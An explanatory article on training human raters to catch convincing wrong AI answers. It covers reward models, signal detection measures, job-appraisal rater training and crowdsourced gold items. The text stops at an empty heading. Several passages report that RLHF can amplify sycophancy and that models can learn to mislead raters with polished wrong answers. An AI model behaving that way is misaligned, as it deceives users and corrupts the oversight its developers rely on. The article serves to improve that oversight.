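# Training raters to catch convincing wrong answers: practice items, feedback and inoculation

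## What rater training tries to change

A rater is a person who judges the quality or correctness of something, such as an answer, an essay or an employee's work. AI developers rely on raters to grade what their models write, but raters predictably approve some wrong answers because those answers look good. Rater training tries to reduce that mistake by changing the rater, through teaching, practice, tests on items with known answers, or preparation against manipulation.

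*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an answer. Someone asks an AI assistant whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant replies that vaccine makers use lyophilization and chromatography, that these processes produce carbon monoxide, and that the claim is therefore sound. Both processes are used to make vaccines, but there is no evidence that they add much to greenhouse gas emissions. A rater with no background in chemistry might look up "lyophilization", find that vaccine makers do use it, and mark the answer correct without checking the claim about emissions.

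A convincing wrong answer is an incorrect answer whose wording, confidence or apparent evidence leads raters to approve it. Technical vocabulary can make a wrong answer convincing, and so can the amount of material in it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

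### How a rater's mistake reaches the model

In the usual form of training from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

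This last step can enlarge the raters' mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that in the ideal case training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has only two answers to a question, a polished wrong one and a plain right one, and at the start gives each half the time. If raters prefer the polished one in 70% of comparisons, its score is about 0.85 higher. After training, the model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time at β = 1 and 93% of the time at β = 3. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but this part of the proof covers any trait that is over-represented among high-scoring answers.

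Developers also use ratings to test models. If a model's score is the share of its answers that raters approve, every wrong answer that convinces them counts as a success. For some tasks a program can check the answers, as when software tests run a piece of code, so raters matter most for tasks where no such program exists.

### How far an explanation can move belief

The best evidence that explanations make wrong verdicts harder to resist comes from an experiment by Danry and colleagues. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines each on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told participants whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their rating. Some participants got only the verdict, while others also got a reason for it. All participants received a mix of honest and deceptive feedback.

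The researchers generated the reasons by prompting GPT-3, an early large language model, to complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" regardless of the facts. They filtered the results for relevance and checked each explanation's logic.

Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and some of the gap may arise because readers who already lean towards the right answer have less room on the scale to move towards it than away from it. There is firmer evidence that deceptive explanations mislead people more than wrong verdicts alone. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Adding a deceptive explanation also lowered belief in true headlines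 further.

But when another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, adding an explanation had no detectable further effect. The wrong verdict alone moved belief in false trivia by 1.19 points. So the experiment does not show that the harm always comes from explanations. When people have little basis for judging a statement, an AI's verdict may be enough to mislead them.

Traits one might want in a rater gave little protection against deceptive explanations. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking resisted them no better than others, and those who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. However, belief in a false headline was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach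 people logic, and also suggest that AI systems could deliberately test their users and instruct those who fail. They tried neither, and measured only immediate effects.

### Four ways to change the rater

Instruction means telling raters what to look for, through a lecture, a written guide or a set of annotated examples. For instance, a lesson might cover arguments whose conclusions do not follow from their premises. Raters may complete the instruction without judging any answers themselves.

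In practice with feedback, the rater judges an answer and then sees the correct verdict. The rater who approved the vaccine answer would learn of the error immediately, and ideally also learn that the processes are real but the emissions claim is unsupported. Raters seldom get this feedback in ordinary work, because nobody tells them which of their approvals were wrong.

Testing on gold items means putting tasks with known answers into the rater's normal workload. Often the tester makes a gold item by planting a flaw in a correct one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses items like this to test AI models that judge other models' work, and the design would work equally well for people. In one item, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The correct version recommends Le Sel. The flawed version recommends Chateau West, which is too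 expensive; a customer review on the same page complains about an $80 meal for two. The most elaborate flawed version also includes a false statement that the assistant had re-examined the budget evidence.

An employer can use gold items to measure raters without teaching them anything, since raters need not be told their results. The scores can be low. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, despite a bonus for passing. The employer can drop raters who score poorly, which improves the group but not any individual's ability. If the employer tells raters what they missed, the test becomes practice with feedback.

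Inoculation shows people a weakened form of a misleading argument or technique, with an explanation, so that they resist it later. Forewarning only tells people that someone may try to mislead them, so a forewarned rater knows that some answers are deceptive but still has to work out which ones.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Raters who catch more wrong answers after training may have learned to recognise errors, or they may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists gaps in training among the reasons such people miss available cues.

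The theory starts from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the rater flags. The miss rate is whatever remains of the wrong answers, so a hit rate of 60% means a miss rate of 40%. (Terminology varies here. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) calls the miss rate the human false positive rate, because there a "positive" is an approval.)

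On this account, each answer gives the rater some impression of wrongness. The impression is stronger on average for wrong answers, but some correct answers look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The rater flags an answer when the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more correct ones. The rater can catch more wrong answers without flagging more correct ones only if the two groups give more distinct impressions.

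Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups of impressions. A rater with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong answers from correct ones. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Raters with a negative c are generally inclined to flag answers, and those with a positive c are generally inclined to approve them.

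A rater might flag 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. The z values are 0.253 and −0.842, so d′ is about 1.10 and c is 0.29, which means the rater leans towards approval. After a warning that AI answers are often deceptive, the same rater might flag 75% of wrong answers and 35% of correct ones. After a course, the rater might instead flag 75% of wrong answers and still only 20% of correct ones.

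| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if 10% of answers are wrong | Accuracy if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 78% | 70% |
| After the warning | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 | 66% | 70% |
| After real learning | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 | 79.5% | 77.5% |

The warning and the course produced equal hit rates but very different d′ values. The warning moved the rater's threshold, making the rater more suspicious. But d′ stayed about the same, if anything slightly lower, so the rater was no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

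The effect of that suspicion on accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. Before the warning, the rater flags 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the 900 correct ones. Afterwards, the rater flags 75 wrong answers and 315 correct ones. The rater catches 15 more errors but rejects 135 more correct answers, so overall accuracy falls from 78% to 66%. With the same flagging rates, accuracy stays at 70% if half the answers are wrong and rises after the warning if more than half are.

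Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which may be wrong. If a missed error in a medical answer does great harm and a false alarm takes a minute of rechecking, the warning could be worthwhile. When 10% of answers are wrong, a miss would have to be more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm for that to hold. So there is no single correct threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that readiness to accept an AI's advice helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can hurt them when it is less accurate.

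People trained to detect lies can behave like the warned rater. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, reviewed earlier research on lie detection and also tested North American law enforcement investigators. Training and experience did not improve the ability to tell truth from deception, but both appeared to make people more likely to answer "deceit". A test containing only lies would therefore have made the training look effective.

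Gold items encourage raters to reject correct answers when every item contains a flaw, because a rater who flags everything gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in AI judges. Their five models together caught at least 99% of planted errors, however elaborate the assistant's account of its own checking. But in the most susceptible model, a more elaborate account raised the share of correct recommendations rejected from 58% to 96%. These figures can't be assumed to apply to human raters, or to cases where the evidence of an error isn't on the page, but they show why a gold set needs correct answers too.

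*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) offers modest evidence that practice can raise d′ in people. Its 290 participants, some working alone and others with help from an AI, judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. They did ten trials with feedback, then ten without. Every group had a higher d′ in the later trials, but nobody practised without feedback, so the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzle. The experiment also showed that the threshold can easily move by itself, since AI recommendations made participants readier to say the theme was present, with no detectable change in d′ or accuracy.

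Both measures rest on assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if impressions of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. Graded confidence ratings can show whether they do, but yes-or-no verdicts can't. A rater who catches all ten planted flaws in a short test has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. Even with this correction, a test this small gives little information about the rater's true hit rate. Any gold set of ordinary size would be too small to detect the fall in d′ from 1.10 to 1.06 in the worked example.

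### Durability and transfer

Durability is how much of a gain remains after a period with no further training. Measuring it takes a second test, days or months after the first, on items the rater has not seen. Skill and threshold again need to be measured separately, since a falling hit rate can reflect a change in either. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, and the remedies factories adopted for it would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. A booster, a short reminder some time after the first training, might restore lost skill or only make raters more suspicious again.

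Transfer means applying what training taught to material the training did not include. In the restaurant item, a rater learns to catch Chateau West, the restaurant that breaks the budget. The easiest test of transfer is a new item with the same kind of flaw, such as an overpriced hotel. A rater who fails it has memorised an answer. A harder test is a new type of error that checking prices will not expose, such as a glowing review the assistant invented for a restaurant within budget.

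A course can produce a real rise in d′ that disappears when the developer releases its next model. Raters may have learned the habits of one system, perhaps a stock phrase that tended to accompany its mistakes, and another system may make the same mistakes in different words.

The hardest answers to prepare raters for are those optimised against the trained raters themselves. Once the developer uses the trained raters' verdicts to train a model, the model's wrong answers start to depend on what the raters learned. If raters reject false claims of having checked the budget, training steers the model away from those claims and towards whatever still wins approval, which may be correct answers or errors that the raters have not learned to see. A gold set written before that round of training contains none of the new errors, so raters can keep scoring well on it while they miss a growing share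 of the errors in live answers.

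## Rater training in job appraisal and essay scoring

Psychologists were training raters long before anyone graded AI answers, mostly people who rate employees or score student essays. These tasks have no answer key, so researchers create one from an expert panel's scores and measure how close trained raters come to it.

### Warning raters about their biases

The older method, rater-error training, tells raters about common biases so they can avoid them. The best known is the halo effect, where one good trait raises every score, so a charming manager also gets high marks for planning. Raters may also be lenient, scoring everyone too high, or stay near the middle of the scale because they are afraid to use its ends.

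Researchers usually judged this training by the pattern of scores it produced. They counted nearly identical scores across every part of an employee's job as halo, and a high average score from a rater as leniency. By these measures, the training worked. Latham, Wexley and Pursell still saw benefits six months after their influential 1975 workshop.

But changing the pattern of scores does not necessarily make them more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, notes that most researchers had assumed, without checking, that fewer biases meant better ratings. Borman tested this assumption in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), using videotapes of actors whose scripts set how well they did the job. Error training did not improve accuracy.

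In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence found that raters who had taken error training gave less lenient scores than untrained raters, with less halo, but were also less accurate. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught a new "response set", a habit of giving certain patterns of scores. Raters had learned that scores should be varied and not too high, which did little to help them recognise good work.

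The script Pulakos wrote for an error-training session shows how this could happen. Trainees watch two tapes, each of a manager talking with a problem subordinate. The trainer introduces the first manager as a very good interviewer, and later tells trainees who gave high marks throughout that they have committed halo error. The criticism is fair for this manager, whom experts scored between 5.7 and 6.1 on a 7-point scale for resolving conflict, developing the subordinate and motivating the subordinate, but only 3.3 for structuring the interview and 3.7 for rapport.

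The trainer adds that people are not typically all good or all bad, and the group discusses looking for both strengths and weaknesses. But the manager on the second tape is bad at everything, with expert scores between 1.5 and 2.8. A trainee who gives this manager 2 on all five scales is off by about 0.5 points on average. A trainee who looks harder for strengths might raise the scores for developing and motivating the subordinate to 5 and 4. That trainee shows less halo but is off by about 1.1 points on average.

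In general, a rater's apparent biases barely predict accuracy. Murphy and Balzer pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of bias and measures of accuracy. One likely reason is that some halo reflects real performance, because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others.

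### A frame-of-reference session

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative. It teaches all raters the same standard for which behaviours belong to each part of the job and how good each behaviour is. Pulakos wrote a full script for a 90-minute session of this kind with 12 to 15 trainees, under the name "rater accuracy training". Later researchers have followed the same outline.

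1. The trainer explains that a job has several parts, like slices of a pie, and that raters should pay attention to each of them.
2. The trainer hands out the scales that the trainees will use afterwards and defines each one. For example, a manager who controls an interview well states its purpose and comes prepared, while one who does it badly lets the subordinate take over at the wrong moments.
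3. The trainer gives examples of behaviour at different levels of each scale. Near the top of the motivation scale, the manager praises the subordinate's expertise and past work in a way that encourages them to meet the department's goals. Near the bottom, the manager offers no support for past performance and little reason to stay.
4. The trainees watch a five-minute tape without taking notes, and then score the manager.
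5. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a flipchart, one scale at a time, and asks trainees who disagree which behaviours they had in mind. The group compares those behaviours with the descriptions on the scale. The trainer knows the experts' scores and uses them to steer the discussion, but doesn't read them out.
6. The group does the same with a second tape.

In many later versions the trainer does give the expert score for each scale, and explains it.

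The expert scores came from seven industrial psychologists and seven psychology graduate students, who agreed closely with one another. They had studied the scripts before watching the tapes, so they knew more about each performance than the trainees could.

Pulakos planned to teach seven scales, but trainees in trial runs could not absorb that much in 90 minutes. Pulakos therefore dropped the two scales whose levels trainees had trouble telling apart.

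### Comparing the two methods

Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to error training, frame-of-reference training, a mixture of the two, or no training. All three kinds of training lasted 90 minutes and used the same practice tapes and scales, so the trained groups differed mainly in what they discussed. Immediately afterwards, the students rated six managers who had not appeared in the training.

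One measure of accuracy was the average distance between a student's scores and the experts' scores. The other, differential accuracy, was the correlation between the two sets of scores across the six managers, which reflects how well the student told better managers from worse ones. Suppose experts give four managers 2, 3, 4 and 5. One rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 2, 5 and 4. Both raters are off by one point every time. But the first is merely too severe and has a correlation of 1 with the experts, while the second puts some managers in the wrong order and has a correlation of 0.6. An employer could correct the first rater's scores by adding a point to each, but no such adjustment would correct the second rater's.

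Frame-of-reference training made students more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy or leniency. Students who got both were less accurate than those who got frame-of-reference training alone. The warnings about bias may have misled them, but the combined session also had less time for teaching the standard.

Pulakos expected the training to work by directing raters' attention, and drew on experiments by Treisman and colleagues in which students listened to a different list of digits in each ear. The students had to tap their desks whenever they heard a letter in either ear. They caught about 80% of the letters in the ear they were attending to and about 23% in the other. Pulakos acknowledges that rating a manager is far more complicated. But if the comparison holds, frame-of-reference training may lead raters to overlook things they weren't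 trained to look for.

In 1994 Woehr and Huffcutt pooled the existing experiments and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal curve, that puts the average trained rater ahead of about 80% of untrained ones. In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues drew on more than four times as many studies and again found that the training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than others. Differential accuracy was among the measures that improved most, which is encouraging because raters cannot raise that correlation just by becoming harsher or kinder to everyone.

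Frame-of-reference training may matter most for judging poor work. In four experiments, 471 students rated tapes of one strong manager and one weak one. Students with and without the training gave the strong manager similar scores, but those without it scored the weak manager higher on five of six scales. Because there was only one tape of each kind, something peculiar to the weak manager could explain the difference. The untrained group also had no practice tape, and practice alone may improve ratings. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the parts of a frame-of-reference session, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

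Frame-of-reference training doesn't always help. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Perhaps the surgeons already shared a standard; Bernardin and Buckley had designed the method for raters whose standards differed from the organisation's. The trial was also small enough that it would miss a true gain of half a standard deviation more often than not.

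### How long the standard lasts, and where it applies

In *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays*, Sulsky and Day (1994) gave 150 people either frame-of-reference training or minimal training. Some then watched and rated people's work straight away. Others watched straight away but rated the work two days later, so they had to remember what they had seen. The rest watched and rated the work two days later, so they had to remember the training instead. The effect of training varied with the delay and with the measure of accuracy.

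Two other experiments extended the delay to two weeks. In *Frame of reference rater training issues*, the training could still improve accuracy after that time. It also helped raters recall more of the behaviour they had watched, but the quality of what they recalled improved only when they had also learned how to observe behaviour. Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, tested raters immediately after training and again after two weeks without using it. The training had a positive effect on their ratings both times. However, professional raters need to retain the standard for much longer than two weeks.

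There is less evidence of transfer. Pulakos's students rated new managers, but those managers were holding the same kind of meeting with the same subordinate, and the students used the scales they had practised on. Changing the scale may remove the benefit. When raters used a behavioural observation scale, on which they record how often they saw each behaviour, only training on that scale made them more accurate.

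### Keeping essay raters consistent

A large exam can need thousands of essay raters, all applying the same standard. They work from a rubric, which describes what an essay must do to earn each score, and from anchor essays that illustrate the scores. Clear wording in the rubric can achieve some of what training does. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* recommends concrete descriptions over vague ones and cites a case where a relatively simple change to a rubric greatly improved scoring quality.

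Raters then practise on essays that a panel has already scored. To qualify for live work, they must match the panel often enough on a further qualifying set. With a short qualifying set, some poor raters will pass and some good ones will fail. If the pass mark is seven matches out of ten, a rater who matches the panel 70% of the time in the long run has a 65% chance of passing. One who matches it 50% of the time has a 17% chance, which rises to 31% over two attempts.

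Scoring programmes can estimate a rater's accuracy better if they keep testing the rater after qualification. They do this by mixing pre-scored essays, called seeded essays, into the live work. For a rater who matches the pre-assigned scores about 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points after ten essays and 9 points after a hundred.

Seeded essays also help supervisors spot drift, a change over time in how raters apply the standard. A rater who consistently scores below the panel has become too severe and may only need a reminder of the standard. A rater whose scores scatter above and below the panel's may need to relearn it. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, uses "drift" only for changes within a scoring session and treats differences between sessions as a separate problem.

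Programmes can control both by making raters recalibrate, scoring another set of pre-scored essays. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, about a graduate school admissions exam, says these sets should test whether raters can score accurately at every point on the scale. A set of average essays could not show that a rater fails to recognise very weak ones.

Drift from one year to the next is harder to see, because a fall in average scores may mean that the raters have become harsher or that the students wrote worse essays. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) study a way to separate the two in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, in which the new raters rescore some of the old essays. Since the essays are the same, a consistent change in their scores points to the raters.

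*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the exam-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, summarises research on how raters' standards changed between rounds of a large testing programme. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On English essays, they became slightly more severe about some traits and moderately more lenient about others. Together, these changes moved students' final scores by an estimated less than one point on tests scored from 432 to 582.

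The total may be small partly because the severe and lenient changes offset each other, in which case ratings of a single trait could have changed more. The small total is also weak evidence that training lasts by itself, since large programmes usually keep monitoring their raters. An employer who trained raters once and then didn't monitor them could see much more drift.

### Differences from grading AI answers

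The managers in Pulakos's tapes were actors portraying a fixed level of skill, and they knew nothing about what the trainees would learn. Outside the laboratory, employees try to impress their managers, and students find out what essay raters like. But an employee or student is rated only a few times, whereas an AI developer can train a model on many thousands of verdicts. Frame-of-reference training could therefore make raters more accurate on ordinary answers without preparing them for answers optimised to win their approval.

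The answer key is also different. An essay is good, more or less, if a qualified panel agrees that it is, so a rater who learns the panel's standard has learned the task. But a factual answer can be wrong even if every expert on the panel finds it convincing, and raters trained to agree with that panel would learn its mistakes. The writer of the practice items therefore needs another way to know which answers are correct. Pulakos's experts had the scripts, and someone who plants a flaw in a correct answer knows where it is.

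## Gold items on a crowd-work platform

Crowd-work platforms let an employer hire hundreds of people online for small tasks, such as checking whether a business listing is correct. The employer seldom meets these workers and can't train them in person. CrowdFlower, a company that ran such jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk and other marketplaces, used gold items to train workers as they worked. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues described the system in *Programmatic Gold* (2011).

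### From the first item to removal

1. New raters start with a training round of gold items. They move on once they have answered four correctly.
2. In live work, the system hides further gold items among the ordinary ones.
3. A rater who gets a gold item wrong immediately sees an explanation of the error.
4. A rater who thinks the gold answer itself is wrong can contest it.
5. The system scores each rater as 1 − missed/shown. A rater who has seen 20 gold items and missed 5 has a score of 75%.
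6. The system removes raters whose score falls below a threshold, which was 70% in Oleson and colleagues' account.

The training round teaches raters, but by itself it filters out very few of them. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no items will, on average, have four right after eight items.

If raters could not contest the gold answers, the system would teach them the employer's mistakes and remove some raters who had answered correctly. In *SemStyle* (2018), which used CrowdFlower to evaluate computer-written image captions, raters consistently missed a few gold questions and successfully challenged others. The researchers revised or removed the questions that raters kept missing.

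An employer who deletes every gold item that most raters miss may delete the ones raters most need to practise on. Most raters will miss an item if its answer key is wrong or if the error in it is very well disguised. The employer has to recheck the answer key to tell which kind of item it is.

### Planting errors in correct records

In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide based on experience at Bloomberg, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) write that gold items suit tasks with objective answers but take time to prepare. Someone has to establish the right answer to each item, and explain it if the item is also meant to teach.

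Oleson and colleagues used a program to make gold items faster. The program took records they knew to be correct and added known types of error. For example, it might change the city in a restaurant's listing. A rater who checks only the name will approve the listing. Because the program made the change, the correct verdict is already known, and so is the explanation that the city is wrong even though the name is right.

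Oleson and colleagues tried the method in two experiments, one with 9,659 business listings and one in which the gold set grew from 10 items to 22,000. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*) conclude from this work that an employer can get high-quality data by using more gold per ordinary item, without paying more. But the experiments provide little evidence about learning. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016, *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*) point out that Oleson and colleagues were mainly interested in quality control and did not focus on measuring how well gold trains people.

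A large gold set also lets each rater do more work. By the time of *SemStyle*, CrowdFlower never showed the same gold item to the same rater twice, so a rater who had seen all the gold had to stop. With one gold item for every four ordinary ones, a rater would reach that limit after 40 ordinary items if the set had 10 gold items, and after 88,000 if it had 22,000.

However, a program can only plant errors that someone has thought of. Raters who have learned to check a restaurant's city may still approve one that closed last year. Planting a flaw in a long AI answer is also harder than changing one field of a record, because the change may contradict a later sentence and make the error easier to spot.

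### When raters recognise the gold

Gold items measure the quality of ordinary work only if raters can't tell which items are gold. Oleson and colleagues describe a case in which raters learned the gold items, and accuracy fell from 97% to 85% over four jobs.

A rater's score on the gold items may not reveal such a decline. Suppose a rater recognises half of the gold items and answers those correctly, but gets only half of everything else right, including the remaining gold items. The rater scores 75%, which is above the threshold, even though half of the ordinary work is wrong.

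Raters can learn which items are gold by doing similar jobs repeatedly or by sharing what they find. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi et al., 2021) warns that workers can easily identify gold questions collectively when a large batch contains only a few, and mentions browser plugins that could alert other workers in advance. Teaching with gold items makes the problem worse, because explaining an error reveals that the item was gold. The item is then no longer a secret test for that rater or anyone they tell.

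Raters can also recognize gold items that look different from ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of gold in a task where people chose the better of two AI answers. One kind was an ordinary-looking pair with a clear winner. The other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. For each kind, the researchers compared the accuracy on ordinary items of people who got all the gold right with that of people who missed at least one. The realistic gold produced a larger gap, so it was better at identifying good raters. The experiment had only 90 participants, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

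Liu and colleagues' method of choosing realistic gold items would be risky for convincing wrong answers. They selected the answer pairs for which a reward model predicted people's preference most confidently. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's prediction matched the human choice for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. But a reward model is trained on raters' choices, so it may confidently favour a polished wrong answer that nearly everyone preferred. Using that pair as gold would penalise the few raters who noticed the error. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the candidates afterwards, but this would solve the problem only if the experts checked the facts instead of just choosing the answer they liked better.

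### How often each answer should be right

Anyone making gold items must also decide how often each label should be the correct answer. The obvious choice is to copy the proportions in the real data. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested this on CrowdFlower with results from an online retailer's search engine. Raters judged whether each product matched the search. For the search "iphone", an iPhone was "Matching" and an iPhone case was "Not Matching". Two rarer labels covered spam and products unrelated to the search.

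The researchers randomly split 255 people into five groups, each with a different mix of gold items. Raters had to pass a training round of 20 items, and then saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones. They were shown an explanation whenever they got a gold item wrong. In the final test data, 83% of the products were "Not Matching". One group's gold items had nearly the same share, at 84%, while another group's had about equal numbers of the two main labels.

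| | Even gold | Gold resembling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of individual raters | 74.9% | 79.0% |
| Share of non-matching products that raters labelled "Not Matching" | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| Share of "Not Matching" verdicts that were correct | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority verdict | 87.7% | 85.0% |

Individual raters did better with gold that resembled the data, but majority verdicts were better with evenly balanced gold. This is probably because raters learned to expect "Not Matching" from gold that resembled the data. That guess is usually right, so it helps the individual. But majority voting cancels out mistakes that different people make on different items, and it can't cancel a bias that most of the voters share.

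The signal detection measures support the same conclusion. If a "Not Matching" verdict counts as a flag, the averages imply a false alarm rate of roughly 28% with even gold and 37% with gold resembling the data, and a d′ of about 1.3 in both groups. So the two groups were about equally good at telling the products apart, and differed mainly in how readily they said "Not Matching".

Evenly distributed gold is also harder to cheat. A rater who always answers "Not Matching" would score 84% on gold that resembles this data, well above a 70% threshold, but only 47% on the evenly distributed gold.

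Le and colleagues conclude that even gold is best, which may be true for an employer who collects several votes on each item. The evidence is thin, though, because only 25 people passed the training with even gold and 17 with gold resembling the data, and the researchers report no test of whether the difference in majority accuracy could be due to chance. They also varied only the mix of correct labels, so it remains unclear whether gold should cover different types of error, such as wrong cities and wrong phone numbers, evenly or in proportion to how often they occur.

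### How little ten gold items reveal

A short run of gold items, like a short qualifying set for essay raters, can remove good raters and pass weak ones. Suppose the employer removes anyone who gets fewer than seven of ten gold items right. A good rater, who is right 80% of the time in the long run, has a 12% chance of being removed. A weak rater, who is right 60% of the time, has a 38% chance of passing.

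| Gold items | Chance that the 80% rater fails | Chance that the 60% rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 38% |
| 20 | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

These figures are for a single check at the end. CrowdFlower kept a running score, which gives a good rater more chances to be removed through bad luck. If the employer checks the score after ten items and again after 20, the 80% rater's chance of removal is 16%, compared with 9% for a single check after 20. The weak rater's chance of avoiding removal falls from 25% to 20%. An employer can avoid some unfair removals by waiting for more gold items before acting on a score, but weak raters do more work in the meantime.

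The table is also based on the assumption that raters' accuracy doesn't depend on the test. Liu and colleagues analyse what happens when raters earn a bonus for passing but careful work tires them. If a rater always put in enough effort to stay comfortably above the pass mark, adding gold items would very quickly make passing almost certain. But the rater can save effort by working less carefully and accepting a slightly higher risk of failing. More gold items make the score more precise, so the rater can safely work closer to the pass mark.

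Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Increasing n from 10 to 100 makes this quantity about 4.5 times smaller. If effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially. In practice, they recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items.

### Removing weak raters or teaching the rest

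A rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether gold items removed weak raters or taught the ones who stayed. Suppose half of a platform's raters are right 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. The platform gives everyone ten gold items and removes those who score below 70%. It keeps about 88% of the good raters and 38% of the weak ones, so average accuracy rises to 74% without any rater learning anything.

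Many experiments can't separate the effect of teaching workers from the effect of removing bad ones. In *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015) gave some of their 1,200 workers either feedback on items with known answers or a training phase before they started. Performance improved by up to 5% compared with no training. But the training also drove out malicious workers, which would raise the average by itself. The experiment by Le and colleagues has the same problem, because people who failed the training round never reached the test data.

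Removing workers who fail gold items may not be enough when a task has complicated rules. *Cicero* (2018), about a system in which crowdworkers debate their answers, reports that filtering workers by their gold scores was ineffective because it didn't teach them the rules. The project replaced it with a quiz that introduced the rules a few at a time and gave feedback on each answer. Workers who scored too low had to retake it, up to a limited number of times. This worked better, but the quiz also screened workers, so the improvement may not have come from teaching alone.

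In another project, removing workers partway through can explain almost none of the results. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, paid 145 people to highlight the names of diseases in medical abstracts. Each person practised on four abstracts with feedback, and then received feedback on a tenth of the later ones. The system was set to block anyone who did badly on three gold abstracts in a row, but it blocked only one person. Good and colleagues say that in earlier tests this kind of feedback measurably improved performance over instructions alone, though they don't say by how much. However, they had already selected their workers with a qualification test, and fewer than half of the 346 people who took it went on to do any work.

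#### Gold that workers can see

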